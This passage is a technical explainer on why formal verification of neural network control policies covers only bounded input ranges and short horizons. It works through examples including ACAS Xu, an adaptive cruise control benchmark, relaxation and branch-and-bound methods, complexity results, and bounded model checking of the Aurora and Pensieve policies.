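# Why learned control policies are verified only over bounded inputs and short horizons, and what this means for deployment

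## What a verified guarantee about a learned policy says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers first applied it to digital circuits and software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, including networks that brake a car, turn an aircraft or set the sending rate of an internet connection. Such a proof holds for every case within stated bounds, which specify a range of starting conditions, a description of the surroundings and usually a length of time. It gives no information about cases outside those bounds, and for learned controllers the bounds are often narrow.

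### Policies and the closed loop

A policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Traditional methods keep a table with a value for each pair of state and action. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many states, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) notes that many uses also need an assurance of stability or safety, which a high reward does not provide.

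Most networks that verifiers handle are small feedforward networks. Numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values before it, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. For the input (1, 1), the first hidden layer computes ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0. The second hidden layer turns these into 0 and 9, and the output is −18.

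A policy that runs a machine forms a closed loop with its environment, because each action changes what the policy observes next. A bad output may do no harm if the next one corrects it, and a crash may still follow a series of outputs that each look reasonable.

Developers usually check a closed loop by testing it in simulation or on the road. Tests can expose a flaw but, as Eliyahu and colleagues stress, cannot establish that none exists, because the inputs are real numbers and even a tiny range contains infinitely many of them. A proof covers every input in the range.

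### Verification queries and their answers

The simplest thing to verify is one call of the network. A verification query consists of a network N, an input condition P, and an output condition Q that describes the opposite of what the designer wants. The verifier looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, and returns it as a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the designer's property is proved. Suppose the designer of the toy network wants its output to be positive for every input. Then P places no restriction on the inputs, and Q is "the output is zero or less". The input (1, 1) gives an output of −18, so it is a counterexample.

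In practice P is nearly always an input box, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Whether a property holds depends on these bounds. Landers and Doryab give the example of a single-neuron network that computes ReLU(2x + 8y). Its output never exceeds 10 if x and y lie between 0 and 1, but it can exceed 10 if they range up to 2.

Many verifiers have a third answer, "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer. Fast verifiers give up completeness by computing an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. If that set overlaps the forbidden outputs, the answer is "unknown", because the overlap may contain only impossible outputs.

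Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *NNV*, a paper on a verification tool of the same name. They tested a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that uses 45 small ReLU networks to choose turn commands. One standard property requires a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An exact method took 1,371 seconds to prove the property for 42 networks and find counterexamples for the other three. An over-approximating version of the same method took 52 seconds, proved the property for 29 networks and returned "unknown" for the other 16. At least 13 of those 16 networks did satisfy the property.

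### One call or the whole loop

The turn property is an open-loop property, meaning that it constrains the inputs and outputs of a single call to the policy. (Control engineers also use "open-loop" for a controller that ignores feedback, such as a cruise control that holds the accelerator in one position uphill and down.) A closed-loop property concerns the behaviour of policy and environment over many calls. For a collision avoidance system, the property that matters is that the aircraft do not collide, which is closed-loop. Open-loop proofs do not establish it because they don't cover how the aircraft responds to a turn command or the next command, which may undo it.

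In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, looking for a legitimate starting state that led there. They usually found one within a minute, and when they replayed it, the original networks did steer the aircraft into the near collision. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

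Random testing would have found little of this. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the two aircraft were also closing in altitude, and only about seven went wrong. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

### The general form of a closed-loop guarantee

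Most closed-loop safety guarantees for learned policies fit one formula:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\;\; \forall d \in D,\;\; \forall t \in [0, T]: \quad x(t) \notin B$$

$$\text{where}\quad \dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x), d), \quad x(0) = x_0$$

The formula means that the state x stays out of the bad set B from every initial state in the set X₀, under every disturbance in the set D, and at every time up to the horizon T. The function f is the model of the environment, which determines how the state changes, and π is the policy. If the controller is digital, it reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading, so π(x) means the action chosen at the latest reading. To prove the formula, a tool typically over-approximates the reachable set, meaning all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, and checks that the over-approximation never overlaps B.

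The whole statement, with its sets, model and horizon, is the specification. Bounds enter it in five places.

X₀ is usually a box, and the proof doesn't cover runs that start outside it. D limits the disturbances that can act on the system. In one benchmark, where a simplified car must steer to a target, the disturbance may not exceed 0.0001 in either direction. The proof covers each run only up to T. The model f is also a bound, because it excludes any behaviour that its equations cannot produce. B contains constants that somebody had to choose, such as the distance that counts as too close.

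X₀, D and f are assumptions, and the proof applies to a deployed system only if the system satisfies them. A modeller can make f permissive, so that it allows everything the real environment does and more. This keeps the proof valid, but a counterexample may then be spurious, meaning that the real system could never produce that run.

### A worked example: adaptive cruise control

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which includes an adaptive cruise control problem. The car with the controller, called the ego car, follows a lead car in the same lane and must keep its distance as the lead car brakes.

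Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which obey

$$\dot{x} = v, \quad \dot{v} = a, \quad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

Here a_c is the commanded acceleration, which the car follows with a short lag, and the last term is air drag. The policy is a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Its output is the ego car's commanded acceleration. The guarantee has the following parts.

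| Part | Value in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Initial set X₀ | Ego car at 10 to 11 m, moving at 30 to 30.2 m/s; lead car at 90 to 110 m, moving at 32 to 32.2 m/s; both accelerations zero |
| Disturbances D | One case only: the lead car's command is −2 m/s² throughout |
| Horizon T | 5 seconds, or 50 control periods of 0.1 s |
| Model f | The equations above, with exact measurements |
| Bad set B | Distance below 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's speed |

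All four tools in the competition proved the property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, treated the network as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 s, so its proof applies to a slightly different closed loop. The problem comes from Tran (2019), where verifying a network of the same size took about five minutes for each two-metre range of the lead car's starting positions, and about 51 minutes in total. Hardware accounts for part of the difference.

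The proof covers two cars on a straight road, between 79 and 100 metres apart. The rear car is travelling at about 108 km/h and the front car at about 115 km/h. The front car then brakes moderately. For every combination of starting values in the box, the gap stays above the required distance, which is about 52 metres at the start, for the next five seconds. This requirement is much stricter than avoiding a collision, so the proof also rules out a crash in those five seconds.

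A controller that simply held the ego car's speed would also satisfy this guarantee, according to the benchmark's own equations. In the least favourable start, the gap is 79 metres and the ego car is travelling at 30.2 m/s. The lead car takes more than a second to slow to that speed, and if the ego car does not brake, the gap is still about 67 metres after five seconds. The ego car would first break the requirement after about 6.6 seconds, shortly after the guarantee ends. The proof does rule out a controller that accelerates hard towards the car in front, but it is weak evidence that the verified controller brakes well.

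The proof also cannot be reapplied after the five seconds, because the lead car has by then slowed to about 23 m/s, far below the initial range of 32 to 32.2 m/s. It would need roughly another 11 seconds to stop.

Ordinary driving contains a great deal that the specification leaves out:

- a lead car that brakes harder than −2 m/s², or brakes, releases and brakes again
- a start at town speeds, or in stop-and-go traffic
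- an ego car that is catching up with a slower car
- another vehicle that cuts into the gap
- a hill, a bend or a wet road
- a radar reading that is late or slightly wrong
- a driver who changes the set speed

The results that exist for some of these cases are less reassuring. Tran moved the lead car's starting position to between 65 and 70 metres, leaving a gap of 54 to 60 metres, or around two seconds of driving at that speed. All four networks in that study then had counterexamples, even though they braked. Tran, Yang and colleagues tried a harsher version with a gap of about 60 metres and a braking command of −5. With a simplified linear model without the drag term, their network kept the required distance only if the lead car started at 27 m/s or more. With the drag term included, it failed at every lead speed they tried, from 24 to 30 m/s. They had trained the network on the linear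 model and took the result as a warning about controllers trained in simulation.

Tran trained the cruise control network without reinforcement learning, to replace a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimisation. The verifier works from the finished weights, so the training method makes no difference to it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) verifies cruise control networks that were trained by reinforcement learning, and its guarantees have no time limit.

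### Safety and liveness

"The distance never falls below the required value" is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A policy can satisfy a safety property without satisfying a liveness property. For example, a car that never leaves the garage is safe but never reaches a destination.

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate safety and liveness properties with Aurora, a learned policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One safety property is that Aurora lowers its sending rate when many packets are lost. One liveness property is that it eventually raises the rate if the connection stays excellent. The version they tested, which they had retrained with ReLU neurons to suit their verifier, failed the liveness property. On a perfect connection, it could keep lowering its rate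 until it reached the minimum, and then stay there.

A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, since it only has to reach one bad state. Refuting a liveness property requires showing that the good event never happens, for instance by finding a loop of states that the system can repeat forever without reaching a good one. Verifiers with a finite horizon therefore often check a stricter statement, that the good event happens by a deadline, which a finite run can refute. Such deadlines can be written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains its two main operators, "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each of which takes a time interval. The cruise control guarantee is □[0,5] (distance ≥ required distance), and "reach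 the target within ten seconds" is ◇[0,10] (at target). The upper end of the interval can be infinite, but in the competition's benchmarks it is a finite number of seconds.

The cruise control benchmark is fairly ambitious for its field because it concerns 50 successive calls of a network. In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues observed that work on neural network verification was typically limited to fairly small networks, single calls and local properties. Local properties cover only a very small range of possible inputs, often one fixed input and its slight perturbations.

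## Why verifiers need bounded input ranges

A verifier cannot run a network on every point in a box of inputs, so it computes with ranges of values instead. The error in these computations grows with the width of the box. Verifiers usually reduce it by splitting the box into smaller pieces, but the computation this takes rises steeply with the number of input variables.

### Interval propagation

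The simplest method is interval propagation, which starts from the lower and upper bounds of each input and computes bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The method is fast and sound, but the intervals don't capture how one neuron's value depends on another's.

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed by two neurons that both receive x, is 0 for every x. If x lies between −r and r, each neuron's output lies in [0, r]. Interval subtraction allows every combination of the two outputs, so it gives a range from 0 − r to r − 0, or [−r, r]. To reach r, one neuron would have to output r while the other outputs 0, which cannot happen because they share x. The error is proportional to the width of the input range.

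Neurons in a layer all read the same values, so interval analysis loses such dependencies throughout a real policy. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, encountered this problem when verifying a policy that moves a simulated surgical robot arm. The policy scores each possible movement and favours the highest, so their safety properties require one score to stay below another. Two scores that rise and fall together can satisfy this at every input even though their intervals overlap. Pore and colleagues found that comparing intervals typically fails on large input domains, so they split the domain into pieces until they could decide whether the property held on each one.

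### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves part of the dependency by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, with known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls the first kind of neuron stably active, the second stably inactive, and all others unstable. A stable neuron is exactly linear over the box, so it adds no error.

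An unstable neuron has l below zero and u above it, so its graph has a kink inside the range. The enclosure is

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). To the left of zero, its height above the ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l), which increases with z. To the right of zero, the height is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which decreases with z. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

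$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}$$

The width is 1/2 = 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 100/20 = 5 on [−10, 10]. The verifier can choose the slope α of the lower line. If α = u/(u − l), the two lines are parallel and the enclosure has that width at every point. Any other slope makes the enclosure wider somewhere.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier combines these enclosures. It works backwards from the output F(x), which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear expression in that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain,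 and obtains

$$F(x) \ge a \cdot x + b \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower bound and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper bound. If this minimum is above zero, the verifier has proved that F is positive throughout the box.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−r, r], this gives a lower bound of x/2 − (x + r)/2 = −r/2 when the lower line has slope 1/2. The computed range is [−r/2, r/2], which is half as wide as the interval answer but still proportional to r.

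The method needs a bounded input box for two reasons. First, the verifier finds l and u for each neuron by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before it, so these bounds ultimately come from the input box. If z could be any real number, no upper line would exist, because it would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above the ReLU on the far right and a slope of zero or less to stay above it on the far left. Second, if an input is unbounded, the minimum of a · x + b is minus infinity unless that input's coefficient is zero.

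Wider boxes also make more neurons unstable. For a first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ and constant b, and a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ, the range of z is

$$w \cdot c + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

The neuron is stable only if w · c + b is at least as far from zero as the sum on the right. Widening the box around its centre increases the sum but leaves w · c + b unchanged. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is stably inactive if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.7, because z is then at most −0.1. If the inputs range up to 1, z can reach 0.5 and the neuron is unstable. Developers often rescale every input to [−1, 1], but this makes no difference, because the weights must grow by the same factor to keep the policy the same.

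A closed-loop proof must also bound the environment model, which often multiplies variables. Li and colleagues bound a product xy with planes. One of their lower planes touches the true surface along two edges of the box of allowed x and y values, and its error at the opposite corner is the product of the box's two widths. Widening both ranges from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10] therefore raises that error from 4 to 400. The errors from each step also enlarge the set of states passed to the next.

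### Exact encodings

Exact methods treat each unstable ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. One way to do this is mixed-integer programming, which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with output y, the encoding adds a switch s:

$$y \ge z,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le u\,s,\quad y \le z - l\,(1-s),\quad s \in \{0,1\}$$

With s = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. The constants u and l make the constraint for the other case redundant. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used for this purpose. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), it is the most widely used formulation for ReLU networks. It needs a finite l and u at every unstable neuron, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*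 that such constants are in general guaranteed only if every input has bounds.

A very large finite constant keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. Solvers begin by letting the binary variable s take fractional values, because the relaxed problem is quick to solve and can rule out many cases at once. Eliminating s from the relaxed constraints gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation and has the same largest gap. Wide bounds therefore weaken the relaxation, and the solver has to try more cases one by one. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, tested several ways of tightening the constants and found that tighter constants can cut solution times considerably.

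A better formulation can recover some of the loss. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square as an example. At the corner (1, 0) its output is 0, but the relaxed big-M encoding allows values up to 0.25, while the tightest possible convex relaxation allows only 0. In practice the gain has been modest. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports that a theoretically stronger formulation brought no significant speed-up in tests by its own developers.

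The other main exact approach is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and tried it on the ACAS Xu networks. Each of these has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of cases would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) linear problems. Reluplex instead starts from values that may violate some of the ReLUs, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

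Reluplex can start without finite bounds on the hidden neurons, but such bounds help because it does not have to split a neuron that they show to be stable. On ACAS Xu, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to resolve all the others.

Katz and colleagues also ran Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries. It answered three in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. They found from its logs that it timed out whenever it could not avoid case splits. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. However, Reluplex timed out on a harder property, that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues attributed this timeout to the large input domain and to that particular network.

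### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with case splitting. The verifier computes linear bounds for a box of inputs and, if they are too loose to decide the property, cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. This works well because smaller boxes have tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a single cut at zero makes the linear bounds exact. Both neurons output 0 on the left half and x on the right half, so their bounds cancel. Plain interval bounds still give [−r, r] on the right half, and dividing that half into k equal pieces only reduces the error to r/k.

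As Li and colleagues describe it, alpha-beta-CROWN usually begins by looking for a counterexample, using gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole box, and splits the box only if these bounds leave the property undecided. It discards every piece on which the bounds prove the property and splits the remaining pieces again. The search ends when no pieces remain or it finds a counterexample. If the time limit expires first, the result is "unknown". A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

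Which input the verifier cuts has a large effect. A simple rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Another rule, which Li and colleagues often prefer, is to cut the input with the largest value of |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where the aᵢ are the coefficients of the linear bound, so that an input with little influence on the output stays whole. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a way to further reduce computation in tools that compute the range of a network's outputs. The tool first runs the network on random inputs, then stops refining any piece whose computed outputs already lie within the sampled range.

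With these rules, the number of smaller boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of d inputs needs k pieces, splitting the box produces kᵈ smaller boxes.

| Inputs | Two pieces per input | Ten pieces per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 10¹² |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |

The ACAS Xu networks and the cruise control policy have five inputs each, which is manageable. For a policy with 30 inputs, splitting each input's range into ten pieces produces 10^30 boxes, and a computer that checked a billion boxes per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all. A policy that reads camera images has thousands of inputs.

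In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) build a grid of this kind into the policy itself. The policy applies one linear rule per cell, which makes it easier to verify. Their largest system has 12 state variables, so dividing each into ten intervals would give a trillion cells, and any usable grid has to be much coarser.

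The same arithmetic applies to wider input ranges. Suppose a verifier can prove a property once it has split the input region into small enough pieces. If each of the d input ranges becomes ten times wider and the pieces stay the same size, the number of pieces grows by a factor of 10ᵈ. With five inputs and the same time per piece, a proof that took one second would take about 28 hours.

A verifier can also split on unstable neurons, as Reluplex does. With m unstable neurons, there are at most 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive states, however many inputs the policy has. But m also rises as the box widens, so a wide range still takes more computation to verify, although the growth has a different form.

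### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory limits how much a cleverer algorithm could help. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

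Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a verification query with linear conditions on a ReLU network has a counterexample. To argue that this is hard, they translated 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-term clauses.

Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had argued that the verification problem is in NP because one can guess a counterexample and check it, but they hadn't shown that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear case applies at each neuron and then solve a linear program. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

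Verification can still be this hard when the inputs are bounded. In the translation from 3-SAT, each input encodes a true-or-false variable as 1 or 0, so the difficult cases fit inside a box of width 1. A box makes verification easier when it is narrow enough, relative to the network's weights, to make most neurons stable. Sälzer and Lange's argument implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of unstable neurons stays below a fixed limit.

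The role of the number of inputs is the subject of work by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They start from an exhaustive algorithm. It cuts the input space, layer by layer, along the boundaries where neurons switch between zero and positive output, until the network is linear on every region. It then solves a linear program for each region. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n neurons per layer, the running time is

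$$n^{(\ell-1)d} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(N)$$

where N is the length of the problem's description in bits. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the first factor is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below 2³⁰⁰ and still far beyond any computer.

The number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent of the running time. An algorithm that took f(d) · Nᶜ steps, with c the same for every d, would be much better, since extra inputs would multiply the running time by a factor that did not grow with the network's size, N. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the parameter d. W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy of classes whose hardest problems probably have no fixed-parameter algorithm, so verification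 has none either unless FPT = W[1].

In their proof for one hidden layer, the difficulty comes from a graph problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to decide whether one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The network has one input per colour, and each node has a whole number as its code. The network's output has a narrow spike wherever an input is within 1/8 of the code of a node of its colour, and further spikes where the sum of two inputs matches a connection in the graph. If a solution exists, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower.

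A verifier has to find the one small region where all the spikes coincide, and each extra input multiplies the number of places to search. Restricting each input to a narrow range around one code leaves a single candidate to check instead of every combination of codes.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that the exhaustive algorithm is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). This hypothesis states that 3-SAT with n variables requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. For any fixed number of layers, they argued, no algorithm can then run in f(d) · N^(o(d)) time, where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Their paper was last revised in September 2026.

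In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent is n times a factor that slowly shrinks towards zero, so for every constant c > 0, the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

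The claim that the exhaustive algorithm is essentially optimal is therefore no longer supported. Neither are the matching lower bounds that Froese and colleagues derived for the number of layers, for computing how sharply a network's output can change, and for a related geometric problem about zonotopes, a kind of polytope common in control. These claims could still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a failed hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The translation from graphs to networks is also still valid, so an f(d) · N^o(d) verifier would yield an equally fast algorithm for the graph problem, but ETH was the stated reason to think that no such algorithm exists.

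The NP-completeness of verification does not depend on ETH, so it still holds, as does the W[ℓ−1]-hardness result. Concluding from the hardness result that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists requires assuming that FPT and W[1] differ. ETH implied this assumption, so refuting ETH removes one argument for it but does not contradict it.

The new algorithm does not make verifiers faster either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Verification queries have the same problem, since the translation would have to express all the network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables.

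### Unrestricted inputs, saturation and clipping

In principle, ReLU networks can be verified without finite input bounds. Reluplex accepts variables without bounds, and the exhaustive algorithm works on the whole input space. Sälzer and Lange proved that if a query has a counterexample, it has one whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the query. A large enough box will therefore contain a counterexample if one exists.

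For a network with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues construct a box that overlaps every linear region, with inputs between −2ᴮ and 2ᴮ. Here B = 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1), where d is the number of inputs and N is the description length in bits. With two inputs and a description of 1,000 bits, B is 48,048, and 2ᴮ has more than 14,000 digits. Linear relaxations over ranges of this size would be too loose to be useful.

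Queries without input bounds also tend to produce useless answers. Along any straight line away from the origin, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, so its output usually grows without limit in some direction. A property such as "the commanded acceleration never exceeds 3 m/s²" then fails at some input, perhaps one where the lead car is a million kilometres away, which is a mathematically correct counterexample but irrelevant to driving.

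Hardware and software often already impose finite bounds. A sensor that saturates never reports a value beyond its limits, and many controllers clip their inputs with min(max(x, lower), upper), which replaces any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports min and max, so a developer can include the clipping in the verified function, and a proof over the clipped box then covers every possible reading.

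This is most useful for a policy with few inputs and a property that should hold over the whole range, such as a limit on the commanded action. It is less useful when the range is wide. Suppose the radar in the cruise control example reports distances from 0 to 200 metres and the car can travel at up to 50 m/s. The benchmark's starting distances span 21 metres and its starting speeds span 0.2 m/s. Covering the full range of just these two inputs would take about 2,400 times as many pieces of the same size. The full range also includes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a five-metre gap at 50 m/s, and the property may fail only for those combinations.

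Clipping bounds only the input the policy receives. If distances are clipped at 200 metres, a lead car 500 metres away appears to the policy as one at 200 metres. A proof about the policy's output still holds, but to prove a closed-loop guarantee, the verifier must track the true distance through the environment model, which requires bounds on the state itself.

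## Why guarantees cover only short horizons

A closed-loop proof must cover many successive calls to the policy. A tool can describe the whole run in one query, but the query grows with every step. It can instead move a set of states forward one step at a time, but then errors accumulate. Random faults also limit the horizon, and a better tool cannot remove this limit, because the longer a system runs, the more likely a fault is to cause a failure.

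### Unrolling the closed loop

Bounded model checking is a search for violations among runs of at most k steps. Eliyahu and colleagues applied it to learned policies in a tool named whiRL. The user describes the closed loop with three conditions. I(x) holds if x is an initial state, T(x, x′) holds if the system can move from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) holds if x is a bad state. The policy is part of T, because its action helps to determine the next state. The tool then tries to solve

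$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)$$

A solution to the formula is a counterexample: a sequence of k states that starts in an initial state, follows the system's rules at each step and includes at least one bad state. If there is no solution, no run reaches a bad state within its first k states, but a run may still reach one at state k + 1.

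Network verifiers take a single network as input, so whiRL makes k copies of the policy and places them side by side in one larger network. For k = 3, a policy with two inputs and one output becomes a network with six inputs and three outputs. The condition T links the inputs of each copy to the inputs and output of the copy before it.

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and k copies of it, one for each call, have up to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora, the policy that sets the sending rate of an internet connection, has 48 neurons, so the worst case is 2⁴⁸ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) combinations for one call and 2³⁸⁴ (about 4 × 10¹¹⁵) for eight. As with ACAS Xu, real verifiers skip most of these combinations.

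Aurora's design also helps the verifier. The policy has 30 inputs, which are the last ten values of three network statistics. At each step, three new values replace the three oldest, so consecutive copies of the policy share 27 of their 30 inputs.

The running time still rose steeply for one property that Eliyahu and colleagues checked, which requires Aurora to eventually lower its sending rate if it keeps losing many packets. This is a liveness property, so whiRL searched for a cycle, meaning a run that returns to an earlier state without ever lowering the rate. The search took the following times on one processor thread:

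| Number of steps k | Time to answer |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Seconds |
| 4 to 6 | Minutes |
| 7 and 8 | Hours |
| 9 and 10 | No answer within 24 hours |

The tool found no cycle for any k up to 8, but Aurora could still have a cycle of nine states. Because it has infinitely many states, it could also keep its rate too high forever without exactly repeating one, and bounded model checking cannot detect that violation at any k. Ruling it out requires a different argument, such as an invariant, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves.

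Running time depends on more than the number of steps. Another property requires that Aurora does not stay at its current rate forever when the connection is excellent, and whiRL checked it up to k = 10 in seconds. The input ranges may explain the difference, since the quick query confines all 30 inputs to very narrow intervals, while the slow one lets ten of them take any value from 2 upwards.

### Bounded liveness

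Searching for cycles does not work for every policy. Eliyahu and colleagues also verified Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each four-second chunk of a streamed video. One of Pensieve's inputs is the number of chunks left, which falls by one at every step, so no state can occur twice. A search for cycles would find nothing even if Pensieve chose the worst resolution throughout.

For such systems they defined bounded liveness, which sets a deadline for the good event. If G(x) holds for good states, whiRL looks for a run in which every state from number l to number k fails to be good:

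$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=l}^{k} \neg G(x_i)$$

The first l − 1 states are a grace period, and the run no longer has to contain a cycle.

One property required Pensieve to eventually choose something better than the lowest resolution if chunks arrive faster than they play. The tool found a counterexample for every k from 2 to 8, in videos of 12 to 36 seconds where every chunk after the first had the lowest resolution. For the same values of k, the tool found no violation of the opposite property, that Pensieve should not keep choosing higher resolutions when downloads are slow. The running time grew from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8, so this guarantee covers roughly the first half minute of a video.

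The original Pensieve picks resolutions at random, with probabilities that its network computes. Since whiRL handles only deterministic policies, Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always picks the resolution with the highest score.

### The wrapping effect

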